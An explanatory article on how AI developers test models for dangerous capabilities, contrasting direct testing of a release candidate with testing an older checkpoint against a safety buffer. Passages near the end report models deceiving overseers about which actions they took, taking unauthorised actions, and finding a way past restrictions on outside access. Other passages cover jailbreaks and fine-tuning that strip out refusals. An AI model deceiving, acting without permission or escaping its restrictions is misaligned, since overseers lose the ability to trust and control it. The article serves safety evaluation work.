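# Testing the release candidate or testing an older model with a safety buffer: two ways to avoid deploying dangerous AI

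## What are the two ways to check a model before release?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little help. The training that makes it useful to a biologist can also make it useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and its developer often can't predict which abilities will emerge. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore test their models for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release them and with what protections.

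A developer can either test the model it is about to release (direct testing) or test a similar older model against a stricter limit (the buffer strategy). The developer sets this limit low enough that if the older model stays under it, the new one is very unlikely to be dangerous. The choice arises because a model keeps changing until shortly before its release.

### How a model comes to release

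Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which gives it broad knowledge, but it still follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it on worked examples, or by scoring its answers and adjusting it toward the ones that score well, a method called reinforcement learning.

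During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Post-training involves a lot of trial and error. According to a book from the publisher Manning, the team behind Tülu 3, a post-training recipe, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models before it had a final version. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the engineering side of reinforcement learning, describes how engineers compare successive checkpoints, look for gains and for abilities that have got worse, and decide which version to accept. The version the developer intends to release is the release candidate.

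The model a developer tests may not be the release candidate itself. OpenAI (2024) tested two versions of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to the system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model), OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on a "near-final checkpoint" and several other safety tests on the version it released on 5 December. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because later post-training had brought only incremental improvements, such as better formatting and instruction following.

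Users also get more than the model itself. The developer may connect the model to tools such as web search, and the developer adds safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and securing its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

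### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Few such tests existed when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called for more of them, focusing on harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals itself. Good behaviour in ordinary use therefore doesn't count in a model's favour on these tests.

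Biological weapons are a good example because the harm is easy to state but can't be tested directly. The danger threshold is the level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without added safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that companies commonly set the threshold for these weapons where a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use one. Evaluators can't ask a volunteer to build a weapon, so they need substitute tests.

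The easiest substitute to run is a set of exam questions about biology. A high score shows that the model has knowledge, but a lack of knowledge may not be what stops an attacker. If experts think the main obstacle is laboratory skill, evaluators can test whether the model helps novices carry out laboratory protocols. They can also run a controlled trial, called an "uplift study". The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes a version in which one group gets the model, another gets only web search, and both attempt specific steps of a synthesis protocol. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution. Evaluators still have to judge how large a difference on harmless steps would matter in a real attack.

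A model may do poorly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators failed to bring it out. Bringing out an ability is called elicitation, and it ranges from better prompts, to tools and software that let the model work in many steps, to further training on the task itself. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* cites findings that even prompt formatting and software settings change scores on reasoning tests. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argued that companies should even train special versions to excel at the dangerous task. The former employee wrote that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that there was limited evidence it had followed through. One reader replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist on release day, since outsiders keep building better software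 around it.

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI said of its o1 results. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that a developer needs an upper bound to show that a model is safe. The developer therefore needs some margin for abilities the tests missed, even when it tests the exact model it plans to release.

### Measuring the model or inferring from another

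In a short post after OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, described two ways a developer can avoid deploying a dangerous model. It can test the model itself before deployment, or it can test a similar older model with a safety buffer. With a buffer, the threshold is conservative enough that if the older model scores below it, the new one is very unlikely to be dangerous.

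He placed Google DeepMind under the buffer strategy, though as far as he knew the company had not yet set its thresholds or buffers. He put Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on dangerous capabilities, in the same group, but thought the revised version followed neither strategy properly and was at best a very weak form of the buffer. OpenAI seemed to rely on testing the actual model, which he thought was going badly, largely because there was too little time. He acknowledged that this strategy wasn't explicit in OpenAI's rules, which barred deployment of any model that scored above "medium" risk after safeguards but also mentioned forecasting.

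His complaint about DeepMind's missing numbers came up again in a later review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework based on "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next risk assessment. The reviewers found no explanation of what the safety buffer was or what determined how often the tests would run.

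Both strategies first support the same claim, that the new model cannot cause a particular severe harm. As an invented example, suppose a developer sets the danger threshold at the point where novices using a model can complete 60 percent of the steps in a laboratory test. Under direct testing, the developer tests novices with the release candidate, finds that they complete 45 percent, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. Under the buffer strategy, it sets an alert threshold at 30 percent and runs the same test with a checkpoint from some months earlier. If novices with that checkpoint complete 25 percent, the developer infers that those with the release candidate would complete less than 60 percent. The safety buffer is the 30 points between the two thresholds, and whether it is large enough depends on how much ability a model can gain between tests.

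A result of 35 percent would mean that the developer can no longer rely on the inference and has to test the new model or add safeguards before going further. It would not show that either model is dangerous.

Weak elicitation can make both strategies unreliable. If the evaluators used a poor prompt, the older model's 25 percent is as misleading as the release candidate's 45 percent. The buffer strategy also assumes that the new model has not improved by more than the buffer allows. Direct testing doesn't need this assumption, which is a reason to prefer it when there is time. But a careful trial on a recent checkpoint may be more useful than a hurried one on the final model. If the buffer is wide enough, the developer doesn't need to test the final model.

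Companies also use a comparison that takes less work and resembles the buffer strategy, except that it measures the new model. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, the developer runs the new model on biology benchmarks and checks whether it scores consistently below an earlier model that the developer has already judged safe to release. The result is reassuring only if the new model is weaker than the old one, or about equal to it and covered by similar safeguards. The comparison is therefore of little use for a model that advances the frontier, which is the case the buffer strategy has to handle.

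### Testing without safeguards, and with them

A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score close to zero on a weapons test, however much it knows. Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore need a version that doesn't refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a "pre-mitigation" model as one with no safety measures applied. The paper notes that if developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, no pre-mitigation version ever exists, and they must build a "helpful-only" version for the test. So even direct testing may involve a model closely related to the release candidate rather than the candidate itself.

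Testing a model without its safeguards matters because safeguards fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Some companies let customers train a model further, and Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers used such services to remove the model's refusals. Someone who steals the weights can bypass the company's filters and monitoring and train away the refusals. In all these cases the attacker gets something close to the model without safeguards, and only a test of that model shows how bad the result could be.

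Tests with safeguards in place check whether the protections work. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends evaluating the whole system as well as the underlying model, since the two behave differently. These results are also only a lower bound on the possible harm, because someone may later find a new jailbreak.

One kind of result can be reassuring while the other is worrying. If a model has the dangerous ability but refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues think the company may be able to offer it through a controlled service, provided it keeps the weights private and invests in protecting them from theft. A high refusal rate alone is very little evidence that the model would be safe if stolen. If a model lacks the ability but readily tries to help with a weapon, releasing it may be safe for now, but the weak refusals are a warning about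 the next, more capable model.

Theft also raises the question of when to test. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that a company can withdraw a public service but can't so easily undo having trained the model. Once the model is trained, its weights can be stolen, and staff may already be using it internally. METR considers tests before release necessary but not sufficient, and wants companies to test before widespread internal use at the latest. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, went further in a remark quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a capable model with bad goals would already do damage during training or internal tests.

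### The problem of timing

A test of the release candidate is the most relevant evidence a developer can have when deciding whether to release, but it is also the last to become available. By then the company has paid for the training and may have a launch date and competitors to consider, so each extra week of testing has an obvious downside. Shevlane and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023. They suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing before deployment, and warned developers against making firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

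The slowest tests are often the most informative about real harm. A computer can run a set of biology questions fairly quickly, while a trial with human novices requires finding participants and giving them time to work. A company in a hurry can keep the questions and drop the trial, but it would then know much less about whether its model helps anyone do lab work.

Testing an older model avoids the rush, but the result applies to a different model from the one being released. How much the two differ depends on what the developer did in between. A checkpoint with 90 percent of the pretraining and all of the same post-training would probably be very close to the finished model, but one with only 70 percent of the post-training might not be. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that capability improvements come increasingly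 from post-training. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. The developer may have months to study an older checkpoint, but still has to show that the remaining training won't carry the model over the danger threshold.

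## How can a test of an older model show that a newer one is safe?

A developer that clears a new model on the strength of an older model's test relies on three premises:

1. The older model scored below the alert threshold.
2. The evaluators' elicitation missed no more than a known amount of the older model's ability.
3. Capability will grow by no more than a known amount before the next test.

If the older model scores below the alert threshold A, elicitation missed at most E, and capability grew by at most G, then the older model's real ability is below A + E and the new model's is below A + E + G. If that total is no higher than the danger threshold, the new model lacks the dangerous ability. In the earlier example of novices in a laboratory, the 30-point buffer would be used up by, say, 10 points of missed ability and 20 points of growth.

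G has to cover the most capable model the developer will make before it tests again, even if it releases several models in between. The argument for testing the release candidate directly is the same, but without G.

The argument also assumes that there will be something to measure before a model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that safety buffers depend on "precursor capabilities", easier abilities that a model acquires on the way to a dangerous one. If the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is smaller than the developer thought, a model may acquire both between two scheduled tests. More frequent testing would help in that case, but not if the two abilities appeared at the same time, for instance because some third factor produced both.

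Barnett and Thiergart consider the assumptions behind safety buffers poorly supported. How much this matters depends on the test. If a developer defines danger as a score of 60 percent on a laboratory trial, the precursor is a lower score on the same trial, and the developer still has to work out how fast the score can rise. If the developer uses exam questions as a stand-in for laboratory skill, a model might become much better at guiding lab work while its exam score hardly changes, and a buffer measured in exam points would provide little protection.

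A sudden jump in abilities is a bigger problem for the buffer strategy than for direct testing, because a developer that relies on the older model's result doesn't thoroughly test the finished new model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such tests could catch a sudden gain in abilities that people might misuse, and that the developer could then hold the model back, as long as nobody has stolen it.

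### Anthropic's 6x buffer

Anthropic (2023) quantified this inference in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter requirements for security and deployment. Anthropic committed to having the next level's security in place before training a model that needed it. This is hard to guarantee because models come in discrete sizes, testing one during training takes effort, and a thorough test can take a long time. A model might therefore reach the next level during training before anyone noticed.

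Anthropic's solution was to make its tests trigger early and to repeat them at fixed intervals. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a pretrained model). It aimed for a 6x safety buffer, larger than the 4x interval, so that training could continue while the tests ran.

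Effective compute puts models trained by different methods on one scale. Raw compute is the number of calculations used in training, but as methods improve, the same number of calculations produces a better model. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. If a new method halves the calculations needed for a given result, a model trained that way has twice the effective compute of one trained by the old method with the same number of calculations. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through the model's performance, for example its cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

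If the danger level is 1 unit of effective compute, a 6x buffer sets the alarm at 1/6, so a model that doesn't trigger it must be below 1/6. Effective compute may grow by a factor of 4 before the next test is due, which would put the new model below 4 × 1/6 = 2/3. That is still under the danger level, with a margin of 1.5x.

This spare factor gives evaluators time to test. Suppose a new training run takes 60 days to reach the 4x mark and continues at the same pace. It needs 50% more compute to reach the danger level, so the evaluators have 30 days to finish. If they take 40 days, the model will pass the danger level before the results arrive.

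The scheme can also fail without a larger training run. Suppose better training methods improve the model as much as an 8x increase in compute would, but the developer's measure of effective compute doesn't capture the gain. The model then goes from 1/6 of the danger level to 8/6, a third above it, without triggering a compute-based test.

Loss can miss gains from better techniques, even though Anthropic's definition of effective compute counts them, because it only reflects how well a model predicts text. Post-training that teaches a model to plan and carry out long tasks could make it far more useful to an attacker while barely changing its loss. Anthropic's three-month test would catch such gains in time only if they stayed below 6x over three months. If measured effective compute also grew by a full 4x, another 1.5x of unmeasured progress would be enough to reach the danger level.

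A developer can enlarge the spare factor by testing more often. According to *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first policy called for tests at every doubling of compute. With a 6x buffer, testing that often would leave a spare factor of 3, but the developer would have to run twice as many tests over the same growth in compute.

The developer also has to translate a buffer in effective compute into a test score. To test whether a model could act and copy itself without human help, Anthropic planned to use tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. These included writing a simple program that spreads to unprotected computers and retraining an open language model to insult anyone who asks its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks.

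Anthropic wrote that it chose this "conservative 50% threshold" to implement the safety buffer, but it gave no calculation linking half of the tasks to a factor of six in effective compute. Such a calculation would have been difficult with the list it published, which had only five tasks that Anthropic described as placeholders. Each success raised the score by 20 points, so a model crossed the threshold when it went from two passes to three, and nobody could say how much effective compute that took.

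If the model triggered the alarm before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and assess how close the model was to the danger level. It might conclude that the test was overcautious because the true buffer was larger than 6x, and write new tests before resuming. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them. A conclusion that the test was overcautious deserves the most scrutiny, because a developer with a half-trained model has a strong incentive to reach it.

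### Google DeepMind's alarm rule

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses the same idea with a longer interval. In version 1.0, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company roughly estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and its alarms "early warning evaluations". A model "passes" an early warning evaluation by showing the dangerous ability, so a pass sets off the alarm. Under a rule given in a footnote, the company should be confident that a model will set off the alarm before the model comes within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. Stein-Perlman, in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and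 unambitious*, read this as a buffer of at least 6x and noted that the testing interval was an "aim", not a commitment.

A model that narrowly avoids triggering the alarm may be only slightly more than 6x below the danger level. The next test is due after 6x growth, which could bring the model to just below that level, so the rule guarantees no extra margin. If training continues while the evaluators work, or if they start a little late, the model can reach the danger level before they have a result. Google DeepMind was free to place its alarms earlier than the rule required, and it promised an "adequate" buffer, but it published no figure beyond the 6x and the three months.

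The "or" in the rule creates another problem, because a developer can scale up its models and improve its fine-tuning at the same time. Suppose three months of fine-tuning progress is equivalent to doubling effective compute. A model just under 1/6 of the danger level would reach about that level with 6x more compute, and about twice that level with the fine-tuning progress as well. It could even pass the danger level before any test is due. With 5x more compute and two months of fine-tuning progress, equivalent to about 1.6x more compute, it would be at about 1.3 times the danger level. To cover the maximum of both kinds of growth, the alarm would have to be set at 1/12 of the danger level.

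Google DeepMind described effective compute as a single measure combining model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. If the measure captured all the gains from fine-tuning, the two kinds of growth couldn't add up in this way, but then a separate three-month rule would have little purpose. Anthropic's version has the same weakness, since a model with 4x more compute and a doubling from fine-tuning also ends up at 4/3.

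| | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4x | 6x |
| Distance from danger at which the alarm is due | 6x | 6x |
| Highest level at the next test, from compute alone | 2/3 | just below 1 |
| The same with an invented 2x gain from fine-tuning | 4/3 | just below 2 |
| Guaranteed spare factor before that gain | 1.5 | none |

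Both companies have since rewritten these rules, but any later scheme has to pass the same check. The strongest model that could fail to set off the alarm must still be safe after all the growth in capability that could occur before the next test result.

### Choosing a threshold when growth is uncertain

So far growth has had a fixed maximum. In practice nobody knows the maximum, and the best a developer can do is estimate the average gain from past models and how widely the gains vary. It can then set the alert threshold so that the chance of a dangerous new model stays below some accepted level:

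alert threshold = danger threshold − expected growth − elicitation gap − z × combined standard deviation

A standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average. The combined standard deviation covers uncertainty about how much the model will grow and how accurately the test measured the older one. The multiplier z depends on the risk the developer is willing to accept. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a result has a 1 percent chance of landing more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average, so a developer who accepts a 1 percent risk uses a z of 2.33.

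In an invented example, a test has a danger threshold of 100 points. The developer expects scores to rise 10 points before the next test, with a standard deviation of 5. It thinks its elicitation missed 5 points, and its measurements have a standard deviation of 3. If the errors in the growth forecast and the measurements are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of 5² + 3², or about 5.8. Multiplying that by 2.33 gives 13.6. The alert threshold is therefore 100 − 10 − 5 − 13.6, or about 71.

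For direct testing, the developer drops the expected growth and the uncertainty about it, which leaves 100 − 5 − 2.33 × 3, or about 88. The figure for the buffer strategy is nearly 17 points lower. Expected growth accounts for ten of those points, and uncertainty about it accounts for the rest.

| Accepted risk | z | Alert threshold for an older model | Highest acceptable score for a release candidate |
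|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 75 | 90 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 71 | 88 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 67 | 86 |

An older model that scores between 71 and 88 is safe enough by this standard for the developer to keep offering it, because 88 is the limit for a model tested directly. But the developer can't use that score to clear the next model. If the older model scored 80, the new one's expected ability is 95 after adding growth and the elicitation gap, and the chance that it exceeds 100 is about 20 percent.

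A direct test of the new model may well settle whether it is safe. With these numbers, if the older model scores 75, its successor would score below 88 about two times in three. If the older model scores 80, that chance falls to less than four in ten. So an alert just above the threshold probably means only an extra round of testing, while one near the top of the range is a good reason to start work on safeguards before the new model exists. The buffer strategy gives the developer this early notice, which direct testing alone does not.

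The alert threshold depends heavily on how much growth varies from one model to the next. If the standard deviation of growth were 15 points instead of 5, the threshold would fall from 71 to about 49, even though the average gain is the same. A developer whose models improve unevenly would get alarms so often that it would end up testing most release candidates directly anyway. The developer has to measure the spread from the results of several models on the same test, rather than choose a convenient value.

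The bell curve is also a convenient assumption, and it leaves out surprises such as breakthroughs, which worry Barnett and Thiergart. A more precise z would not correct a wrong estimate of how often breakthroughs happen. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough that adds another 40 points. An older model scoring just below 71 would then have about a 3 percent chance of a dangerous successor, three times the accepted risk. To get back to 1 percent, the developer would have to lower the alert threshold to about 45.

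Statistics can't determine the 1 percent limit on risk either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability thresholds as a kind of risk acceptance criterion, a condition under which a risky activity may go ahead, and suggests using explicit limits on risk to help set them. In the formula, that limit determines z. A developer that publishes an alert threshold without stating its accepted risk has still accepted some risk, but outsiders can't tell how much or how it adds up over repeated clearances. If ten clearances in a row each have a 1 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is nearly 10 percent.

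METR made a calculation of this kind for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It used the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide 95 percent interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, METR resampled its data many times. From each sample, it estimated the model's current horizon and the rate at which horizons had been growing, then projected the horizon forward at that rate. It counted the growth from a date before the model's release, since OpenAI might already have had similar models in-house. It then took the value that only 2.5 percent of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because each sample produced both estimates, METR didn't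 have to assume that the errors in the two were independent.

METR compared this figure with 20 hours, a level it still considered too low for the two dangers it was studying: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can obtain resources and evade shutdown on its own. It concluded that further models on the same trend would pose little risk of either. The 2.5 percent applies only if the trend holds. METR said it couldn't rule out that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute would break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it hadn't independently verified.

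### The elicitation gap

In the example, the 5 points for missed ability are the hardest to defend. A developer can measure growth by running the same test on successive models, but it can't measure ability that its evaluators failed to bring out. It can only discover that ability later, when someone gets better results from the same model.

The difference is sometimes large. Barnett and Thiergart describe hacking tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of one type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer that had set its threshold using the first result and an allowance of 5 points would have needed an allowance more than ten times as large. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper limit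 on what a model can do.

That conclusion is a serious objection to any fixed value for the gap, but the target is more manageable for misuse by people, because evaluators only have to elicit as much capability as the attackers they are worried about could. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls for estimating the score a model could reach with the effort a motivated attacker would put in. The paper leaves open how much elicitation is enough, since a score can always be improved further. Attackers with the resources of a state might match or beat the company's evaluators, and a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

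An older checkpoint may have a larger gap than a finished model. Anthropic noted that a model partway through training hasn't had all its fine-tuning, which may be slow or expensive, and that its performance may not rise in proportion to compute. The company planned to do some fine-tuning before such tests and rely on the safety buffer to cover the rest.

### One margin for several jobs

Anthropic's 6x buffer was meant to cover more than growth between tests. It also had to let training continue while the evaluators worked and make up for weak results from unfinished models. Anthropic said that, because of the buffer, it would rarely need to withdraw a released model over abilities that the tests had missed and someone discovered later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that a buffer should give the developer time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold.

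Each of these purposes uses up part of the buffer, and on a scale of effective compute the factors multiply. Growth of 4x between tests and another 1.5x during them uses up a 6x buffer, so a developer that sets one has covered only those two purposes, even if it mentions all four. If mid-training tests also understate a model's ability by a factor of 1.5, the buffer has to be 9x. If users then build tools that add the equivalent of another 2x after release, it has to be 18x, and the alarm has to go off at 1/18 of the danger level.

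Anthropic's expectation about withdrawals is more reasonable for a model that it tested directly than for a newer one that it released on the strength of that test. If the tested model was just under the alarm, it has the full 6x buffer to cover abilities that the tests missed or that users discover later. After growth of 4x, the newer model has only 1.5x left for the same purpose.

Adding together the worst-case allowance for everything the buffer must cover can make it larger than necessary. Some of the abilities that evaluators miss are the same ones outsiders discover later, and a developer shouldn't count them twice. Anthropic had already included some of this allowance in its definition of the danger level, which counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the ability with extra post-training costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost. Any further elicitation allowance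 only has to cover what the company's best techniques would miss.

Independent errors also partly cancel out, so a combined margin can be smaller than the sum of separate ones. In the points example, separate 1 percent margins for growth and measurement would be 11.6 and 7.0 points, or 18.6 in total, while the combined margin is 13.6. This reduction applies only to the random part of the buffer, which must still include expected growth and the expected elicitation gap in full. Errors that tend to occur together don't cancel either. For example, a test that doesn't measure some new skill will understate both the older model's ability and the growth since.

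The need for time to prepare safeguards is different, because a developer can meet it by pausing training instead of enlarging the buffer. Suppose tests take place every three months and safeguards take four months to build. A model may cross the alert threshold the day after a test, and the developer won't know until the next one. If work on safeguards starts only then and training continues, the threshold has to be set so that a model crosses it seven months before reaching the danger level. The wait for the next test would use up Google DeepMind's three months of fine-tuning before work on safeguards began.

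If the developer pauses when the alarm goes off, it can do without the extra four months. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the alert level before safeguards were ready. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. A developer that doubts it would really pause needs a larger buffer, with the alarm set months earlier. Even during a pause, customers or anyone who has stolen the weights can get more out of a model they already have, so the buffer has to include the allowance for later improvements either way.

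## What does testing the release candidate show, and what does it leave out?

A developer that tests its release candidate doesn't have to estimate how much capability has grown since an earlier test. It still has to allow for abilities the test missed, and it gets the result only after building the model.

### The steps of a direct test

A thorough direct test has seven steps:

1. Fix the version. The evaluators save a copy of the release candidate, with the instructions and tools that users will get.
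2. Remove or bypass the refusals, so that the copy answers harmful requests.
3. Elicit its abilities with better prompts, tools and, ideally, further training on the dangerous task.
4. Measure what it can do, using automated tests, probing by experts and trials with human novices.
5. Compare the results with the danger threshold, leaving a margin.
6. Put the safeguards back and try to defeat them.
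7. Decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions or hold it back.

Strictly speaking, any training after the evaluators fix the version makes the tested copy an older model. This happened with o1, and OpenAI judged that the later changes were too minor to affect its test results, which amounts to using the buffer strategy with a very small allowance for capability growth.

Developers can easily make mistakes when removing refusals from the test copy. Bowen and colleagues want that copy to refuse nothing and to match or beat the release candidate on harmless questions. They reviewed company reports and found that Meta had run hacking tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused some requests. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused. Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, although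 customers could remove those safeguards from some Gemini 1.5 models by training them on data they chose.

Even occasional refusals can change whether a model is judged dangerous. Suppose a test copy refuses a fifth of the questions and scores 60 percent overall. It correctly answered 75 percent of the questions it attempted. If the danger threshold is 70 percent, a developer that scores refusals as incorrect answers will wrongly conclude that the model is below it.

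Evaluators also have to read the records of failed attempts, because a model may fail when a tool crashes or when it misreads the required format. If fixing such problems raises the score sharply, the first score was low because of the test setup.

A developer can skip much of this work for a model that is far from dangerous by first running an easier version of the test, which any model capable of the real task would pass. If the model fails the easier version after reasonable elicitation, the developer will learn little more from the hard one.

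How long the automated tests take depends mostly on the length of each task, since evaluators can run many copies at once. Exam questions take little time, but long tasks can take much more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built for such tasks, a kind of model that may work alone for hours, days or even weeks. In one internal evaluation, the model took an hour to find a way past the restrictions on its outside access. Earlier models had given up. Evaluators who stopped every run after 30 minutes would have concluded that this model couldn't do it either.

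Testing that depends on people usually takes weeks, but some outside testers told Axios that they now sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks. In May 2026, introducing a podcast about METR's work, Rob Wiblin described a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a malicious Claude, Anthropic's model, and working out how to get away with running an unauthorised AI system there. That was one person examining one set of safeguards, and a trial with novices involves many more people.

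### What the developer gains

The main benefit of testing the release candidate is a shorter safety argument, which doesn't have to allow for growth in capability between the tested model and the released one. In the earlier 100-point example, removing that allowance raised the highest acceptable score from 71 to 88.

Direct testing also provides evidence about behaviour. Capability usually rises from one model to the next, so a developer can at least try to set a limit on the rise. Behaviour has no such trend, and a new model can be less honest than the one before. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason in September 2026, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than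 its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Testing GPT-6 Astra would not have revealed this. A larger capability buffer wouldn't have helped either, since the problem was how the model used its abilities. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests it thought the problem came from the reinforcement learning. If it did, a checkpoint from before that stage might have looked fine too.

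The third kind of evidence concerns safeguards. The refusals that a developer trains into a model are specific to that model, and its successor may have different weak points. The developer can reuse its filters and monitoring, but it still has to check that they work on the new model.

OpenAI ran such a check on its long-running model. It had paused internal access after the model took unauthorised actions that the existing pre-release tests hadn't captured. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. This is useful evidence about known failures, but the replay showed much less about whether the safeguards would catch new ones, because OpenAI had built them in response to such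 known failures.

### Why a clean result still needs a margin

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 26 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten failures only rule out success rates above about 26 percent.

Thirty failures and no successes bring the limit down to just under 10 percent. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so getting it down to 1 percent takes about 300 failures and no successes.

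| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 10 new tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.5% |

The last column matters because an attacker can try again. In hacking, an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, and can repeat it with little effort. In biology, each attempt uses up materials and laboratory time, so a low success rate is more reassuring.

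The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose evaluators give the model ten tasks and three tries at each, and it fails every time. If the model would get the same result each time it tried a given task, the thirty failures provide only as much evidence as ten. The model might still be able to do 26 percent of similar tasks.

Adding tasks can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with thirty of them would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. A model that failed on all thirty might still be able to exploit nearly one such flaw in ten. Outside evaluators also often share a single access point that caps the number of requests, so they may run out well before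 they reach 300 runs.

Human trials have the same difficulty. In a hypothetical trial, 20 novices attempt a task with a model and 20 attempt it with only web search. Seven people in the first group succeed and five in the second, a difference of 10 percentage points. With groups this small, the true difference could be as high as about 34 points at the same level of confidence. A developer that considers a 30-point gain dangerous can't clear the model on that result, even though the observed gain is only a third as large. With 200 people in each group and the same percentages, the upper limit would be under 18 points.

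These limits only apply to tasks like the ones in the test. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model's score on some hacking questions predicts its score on others from the same set. But attackers aren't restricted to those kinds of tasks, and they may find approaches that the evaluators never considered. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model may be able to learn from the material in its context. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task could pick up the missing skills while working on it, so narrow failures across the parts are more concerning than clear ones.

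The margin also has to cover weak elicitation and any improvements that users make after release. More runs don't help with either, because three hundred failures with a poor prompt only give a precise estimate of how well the model does with that prompt.

### Models that recognise a test

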